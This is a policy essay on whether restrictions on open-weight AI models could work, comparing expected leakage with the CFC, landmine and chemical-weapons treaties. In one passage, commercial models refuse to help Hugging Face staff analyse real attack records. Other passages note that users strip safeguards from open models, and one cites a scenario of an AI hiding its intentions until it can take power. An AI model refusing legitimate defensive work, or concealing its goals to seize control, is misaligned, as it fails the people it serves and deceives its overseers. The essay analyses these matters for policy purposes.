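| Abilities of open models | Anyone | Downloading and testing them |
| Private use of open models | Usually only the user | No public record |
| Smuggled chips | Outsiders, in part | Court files, trade statistics, advertisements |
| Rented computing | The cloud company | Customer and usage records |
| Stolen weights | The owner, sometimes | Security logs, or a copy that turns up elsewhere |
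| Distillation | The provider of the original model, in part | Unusual patterns of requests |
| Falling costs | Anyone | Published prices and tests of released models |

The total supply of chips is much easier to measure than where they end up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases its estimates on company accounts, public disclosures and analysts' reports, which works because a few large companies make most of the chips. Air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11, but a smuggled chip in a data centre gives off no distinctive trace that a distant station could detect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

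## What leakage rates imply for restricting available AI models

Secret CFC-11 production, at about 5 per cent of its former peak, will delay the ozone layer's recovery by roughly a year. If 5 per cent of the people who could misuse a dangerous AI model kept their access to it, the result might be equally mild, or it might be a disaster, depending on how harm grows with leakage. That relationship differs across the three treaties.

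### How harm depends on leakage

The harm from CFCs is roughly proportional to the amount emitted, so a ban that stops 95 per cent of emissions prevents about 95 per cent of the harm, regardless of who releases the rest.

Landmines cause harm in many small incidents. Fewer mines mean fewer victims on average, but a hundred mines in a farmed field injure more people than a thousand in an abandoned one.

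With chemical weapons, one success can cause most of the harm, as the attack on Ghouta did in Syria. For harm of this kind, the important number is the chance of at least one success. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose 10,000 people hold a dangerous model and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If a restriction stops 95 per cent of them, 500 remain and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But if each holder's chance is 1 in 100, the same restriction barely lowers the risk, because the chance that at least one of the remaining 500 succeeds is still over 99 per cent.

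| Each holder's chance of success | Risk with 10,000 holders | Risk with 500 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

The risk in the second row would fall to 5 per cent only if a restriction left just five holders, a leakage rate of 0.05 per cent. The lowest leakage rate in the CFC cases was 1.9 per cent.

Nobody knows *p* for any AI model. It depends on what the model can do and on the steps that remain, such as getting ingredients and spreading an agent. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but one person could post a working method online and raise everyone's chances, or the same obstacle could stop everyone.

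### Who is left after a restriction

The calculation also assumes that the 9,500 people whom the restriction stops are typical of all 10,000. If instead 100 of the 10,000 are determined, with a 1 in 100 chance each, and the other 9,900 have a 1 in a million chance each, the total risk is 64 per cent, almost the same as before. A restriction that stops 9,500 of the casual holders and none of the determined ones cuts the risk only to 63 per cent. Stopping 50 of the determined holders would cut it to about 40 per cent.

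The chemical weapons record suggests that determined users do tend to remain after a ban. Syria's government kept some sarin ingredients after giving up most of its stock, and Islamic State captured the materials it needed. But determined groups are not always competent, and Islamic State's mustard agent killed very few people. A capable model could supply some of the skill such groups have lacked, which would raise *p* among the people a restriction is least likely to stop.

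### Why counting copies does not help

A foam maker who uses up a tonne of CFC has to buy another, so closing the factories eventually ends the use. But running a model does not use up its file, and a single surviving copy is enough to replace every deleted one. The share of copies that survive a ban is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on who has which capability, for how long and with how much computing power.

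Time matters because the risk accumulates. If the 1 in 10,000 chance in the example is a yearly one, 500 holders create a 5 per cent risk each year and a 39 per cent risk over ten years. Computing power matters because a model file is useless to someone who cannot run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Someone without that hardware can still download the file and keep it until chips get cheaper.

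### The case for partial restriction

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, defends restrictions even though some people will evade them. He opposes a general ban on open models, but wants the government to test all highly capable models, open or closed, and to outlaw those that fail. The US government's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open models.

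He responds to the objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban. Governments keep gun laws and the ban on child sexual abuse images, he points out, even though some people break them. American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, where most people get and run open models. An outlawed model would survive only in places that ordinary companies avoid.

Smuggling of CFCs into the United States declined although customs officers caught only a small share of the gas, partly because owners scrapped the machines that needed it. Demand for an outlawed AI model might also fade as better legal ones appear, though it would last longest among people who want the model for its dangerous abilities.

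Partial restriction also delays access to a model, but the value of the delay depends on who is delayed. The preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models restriction as a race in which each group obtains an adequate substitute for the withheld model after a random time. The rates below are the preprint's illustrative assumptions, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Has one within a year despite the restriction | Increase if the developer releases the model at once |
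|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual misusers | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 100 points |

On these numbers, restriction holds back casual misusers most, defenders less, and sophisticated attackers least, because those attackers can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Partial restriction therefore helps most against harms that many unskilled people cause and least against a catastrophe that a few skilled people could cause.

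Commey then compared four policies: keeping control of an AI model, giving it to selected defenders before the public, releasing it with safeguards, and releasing it with almost none. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, defenders first in 31 per cent, continued control in 18 per cent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities. When he widened the range of assumptions, continued control came out best in 32 per cent. He lists six unmeasured quantities that his comparison depends on, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes.

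Sophisticated users can remove an AI model's safeguards, but the safeguards can still deter casual misusers, just as customs checks deter people who would not forge shipping papers.

### The case for defences instead of bans

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies also signed. The signatories concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

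MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers in December 2026 that these models lower AI costs across many industries. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban on Chinese models would also invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

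The best evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the leading commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Running it on their own machines also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

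This case supports public release less than it seems to. Commey notes that a response team could keep a vetted model on its own servers without anyone publishing it, or that a commercial provider could offer an emergency mode to identified responders. Attackers also benefit from open models. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

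The balance between attackers and defenders also differs between fields. Software companies can often write a patch quickly, although it protects only the users who install it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that defenders will have the advantage in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

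Some companies in this debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and several other signatories rent out computing power. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit from rules that slow its open competitors.

For models that people have already downloaded, the argument against bans is the strongest of the three. A ban could not recall the copies, and the people most likely to keep using them would be those it was meant to stop, but this does not justify publishing the next, more capable model.

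### The case for controlling models before release

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei said that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, curbing large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released.

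*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The June 2026 restrictions on American models show how much power a government has over a model that its developer still controls. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. No government could have Kimi K3 switched off in this way, because Moonshot published its weights 11 days after announcing the model.

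Chinese AI developers have changed their releases before any law required it. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on advanced AI. By mid-November Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of theirs, according to Ding and Anderson. The Montreal Protocol similarly led companies to cut CFC production before their deadlines. The AI developers may also have had commercial reasons, and users can still download the older models.

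Control at the source also leaks, because chips are smuggled and training costs are falling. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a rule that bound only some developers would soon lose its effect when a developer it didn't cover released a similar model.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, at least on biological weapons. The case for control before release depends heavily on China agreeing.

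### Release rules tied to capability

In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous releases after mandatory tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel proposes stricter conditions for more capable models, with access to some weights limited to verified users.

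China's draft rules are the most specific. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists their thresholds, which include training with 10²⁶ calculations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong model, took only about a twenty-fourth of the computing threshold. Developers would find it harder to avoid the ranking test by training efficiently, but a model could be exported freely as soon as ten others overtook it, even though its abilities had not changed.

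Leakage from restrictions on AI models would probably resemble CFC smuggling in the 1990s, because developers in countries without restrictions could keep publishing models. Özcan et al. describe a small example from 2025. OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss for extra safety tests. Its staff deliberately trained the model to do harmful things and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

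The release of an open model that breaks a standard is easy to detect. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can download an open model and test it, so rival governments would not have to trust each other. They suggest that American and Chinese experts begin with a technical working group. But detection would not undo the release. Scientists took five years to find the illegal CFC-11, and China could still stop production by closing the factories. Testers might find a dangerous open model within days, but shutting down its developer would not remove the copies already downloaded.

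A developer could also pass the test with a model that is more dangerous than it appears. Users can train new abilities into a model after release, so testers have to try harmful training themselves, as OpenAI did. Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) argue in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a model that cannot answer dangerous biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. MacCarthy cites a researcher who asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus and received an answer. The anecdote shows that someone had removed the safeguards, but not whether the answer would work.

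American release rules might also face a constitutional challenge, because courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade that would make compliance more attractive. American laboratories would get the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly release capable open models, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. This would give users a tested alternative, and cheap substitutes reduced demand for CFCs. But it would not satisfy people who want the abilities the evaluation is meant to keep out.

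### Limits on hosting sites and cloud companies

If the government outlawed a model, Hugging Face would have to delete it and cloud companies would have to refuse to run it. Users would probably disguise the model, much as CFC-12 was relabelled as a legal refrigerant. They could rename it, alter its weights slightly and upload it again, and a site that searched only for exact copies would miss it. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models from which users have removed the safeguards. Its staff could find some disguised copies by comparing weights or testing how the models behave.

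Private copies are much harder to find. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. China has blocked Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the models downloaded from it. Developers can therefore publish abroad despite a block at home, but this figure does not measure how many people in China get around the block to download models.

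Limits on cloud companies would work best for the largest models, because few people own 64 AI chips and a cloud company knows its customers. They would do little about models that fit on a gaming graphics card. Since these smaller models match the abilities of the world's best models within about a year, the limits would mostly delay access to a given ability.

Licence terms are weaker still. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for the Chinese military (Özcan et al., 2025).

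### Computing licences and draft treaties

Most draft AI treaties would regulate any training run above a certain number of calculations. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The table adds the European Union's threshold for extra duties and the threshold in China's draft export rules. For each threshold, it gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to reach it in 100 days if each chip runs at about a third of its maximum speed.

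| Limit (calculations) | Where it appears | H100 chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil | One chip for 35 days |
| 10²³ | Treaty draft by Bilge | 35 |
| 10²⁴ | Proposal by Trager and others | 350 |
| 10²⁵ | Campaign group PauseAI; EU AI Act | 3,500 |
| 10²⁶ | China's draft export rules | 35,000 |

The lowest limit would cover work that one chip can do in five weeks. Enforcing it would be like counting the small workshops that now make landmines. The highest limit applies to a few large companies that governments can watch, but it would not have covered DeepSeek-V3.2. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed limit. Miotti and Wasil therefore want treaty members to review the treaty's limit at least once a year.

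Computing licences would leak through smuggled chips and computing power legally rented abroad, much as CFC controls leaked through smuggling and the feedstock exemption. Outsiders can detect some of the smuggling, but only cloud companies' own records would reveal the rentals. Pressure for tighter chip controls is growing in Congress, partly because of the allegations that Megaspeed helped supply China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

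A treaty would also need a way to find a state that trains a forbidden model in secret, as Syria hid part of its chemical arsenal. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They recommend continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, with inspectors visiting sites where the data look suspicious. Some of these inspections would be automatic, because states rarely request an inspection of a country with a powerful protector, as Syria's case showed.

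Electricity use is the closest equivalent to CFC-11 in the air, but it is a much weaker sign of a violation. A cluster of 3,500 H100s draws roughly 5 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary factories, and its power use looks the same whether it is training a medical model or one for cyberattacks. Chips are like chlorine, which has many civilian uses, rather than sarin, which has almost none. The researchers add that technology companies pay AI specialists far more than international inspectors earn, and that inspection rules would need constant revision as the technology changed.

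Informants may reveal more about secret programmes than instruments do. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme and that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work in 2002. A secret AI training project would need many skilled staff, so protecting whistleblowers could be one of the cheaper ways to verify a treaty.

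In all these proposals, governments have the most leverage before publication. The United States planned to control exports of model weights, but dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. According to *The open weight paradox*, open models already exceeded the abilities the rule was meant to restrict.

### Which misuse could tolerate leakage

A restriction on AI models with leakage rates like those of the ozone treaty would be a clear success against spam, routine fraud and harassment, because many people commit these offences and each does limited harm. Stopping 95 per cent of offenders might prevent less than 95 per cent of the harm, since the most active would be the most likely to continue, but it would still help a great deal. Such a rate would be hard to achieve, because people have already downloaded models that are good enough for much of this work.

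Most hacking, like landmine use, does damage in separate incidents, and some victims lose far more than others. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that society can wait for a first serious warning about hacking. He expects that hackers may cause billions of dollars in damage, but that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. An attack that spread by itself through widely used software, or an attack on a power grid, would not fit this pattern, because a single success could do most of the damage.

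Chemical weapons fall in between. One attack can kill more than a thousand people, so leakage rates like those of the treaties would be too high if many people with a leaked model were capable of an attack. But the poison does not spread from person to person, and an attacker still needs tonnes of ingredients and a way to deliver the poison. Controls on those ingredients would still work after a model had leaked.

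A pandemic virus could spread worldwide from one release, so even the favourable result in the worked example, a 5 per cent risk, would be intolerable. If the pandemic killed 10 million people, that risk would equal 500,000 expected deaths, more than 300 times the number that chemical weapons killed in Syria.

Alexander thinks that even here a warning would probably come first, because most bioterrorists fail and AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He expects a small attack to alarm governments into acting. He acknowledges that attempts may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack happens before AI makes large ones possible. The history of chemical terrorism makes this objection stronger than he allows. Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State made their poisons about 20 years apart, whereas open models catch up with closed ones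 in months. A ban after the first attack would also leave every published model in circulation.

That makes checks on physical materials especially important. Özcan and her co-authors recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might need whichever AI model they used. Such screening would not depend on how many copies of a model existed.

Alexander makes an exception for an AI system that tries to take power from humans, because a capable one would hide its intentions until it was ready, giving no warning. Any leakage would be too much if a single copy could succeed. But he thinks open models pose a limited threat for now, because the best closed models are about six months ahead and could help people prepare if their developers can make them safe.

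Leakage rates do not apply to Amodei's main concern, which is governments that build their own models for war or repression. A state that trains a model in secret for its army does not need anyone to publish or leak it. Such a state can also stay outside any agreement, as Russia has with the landmine ban.
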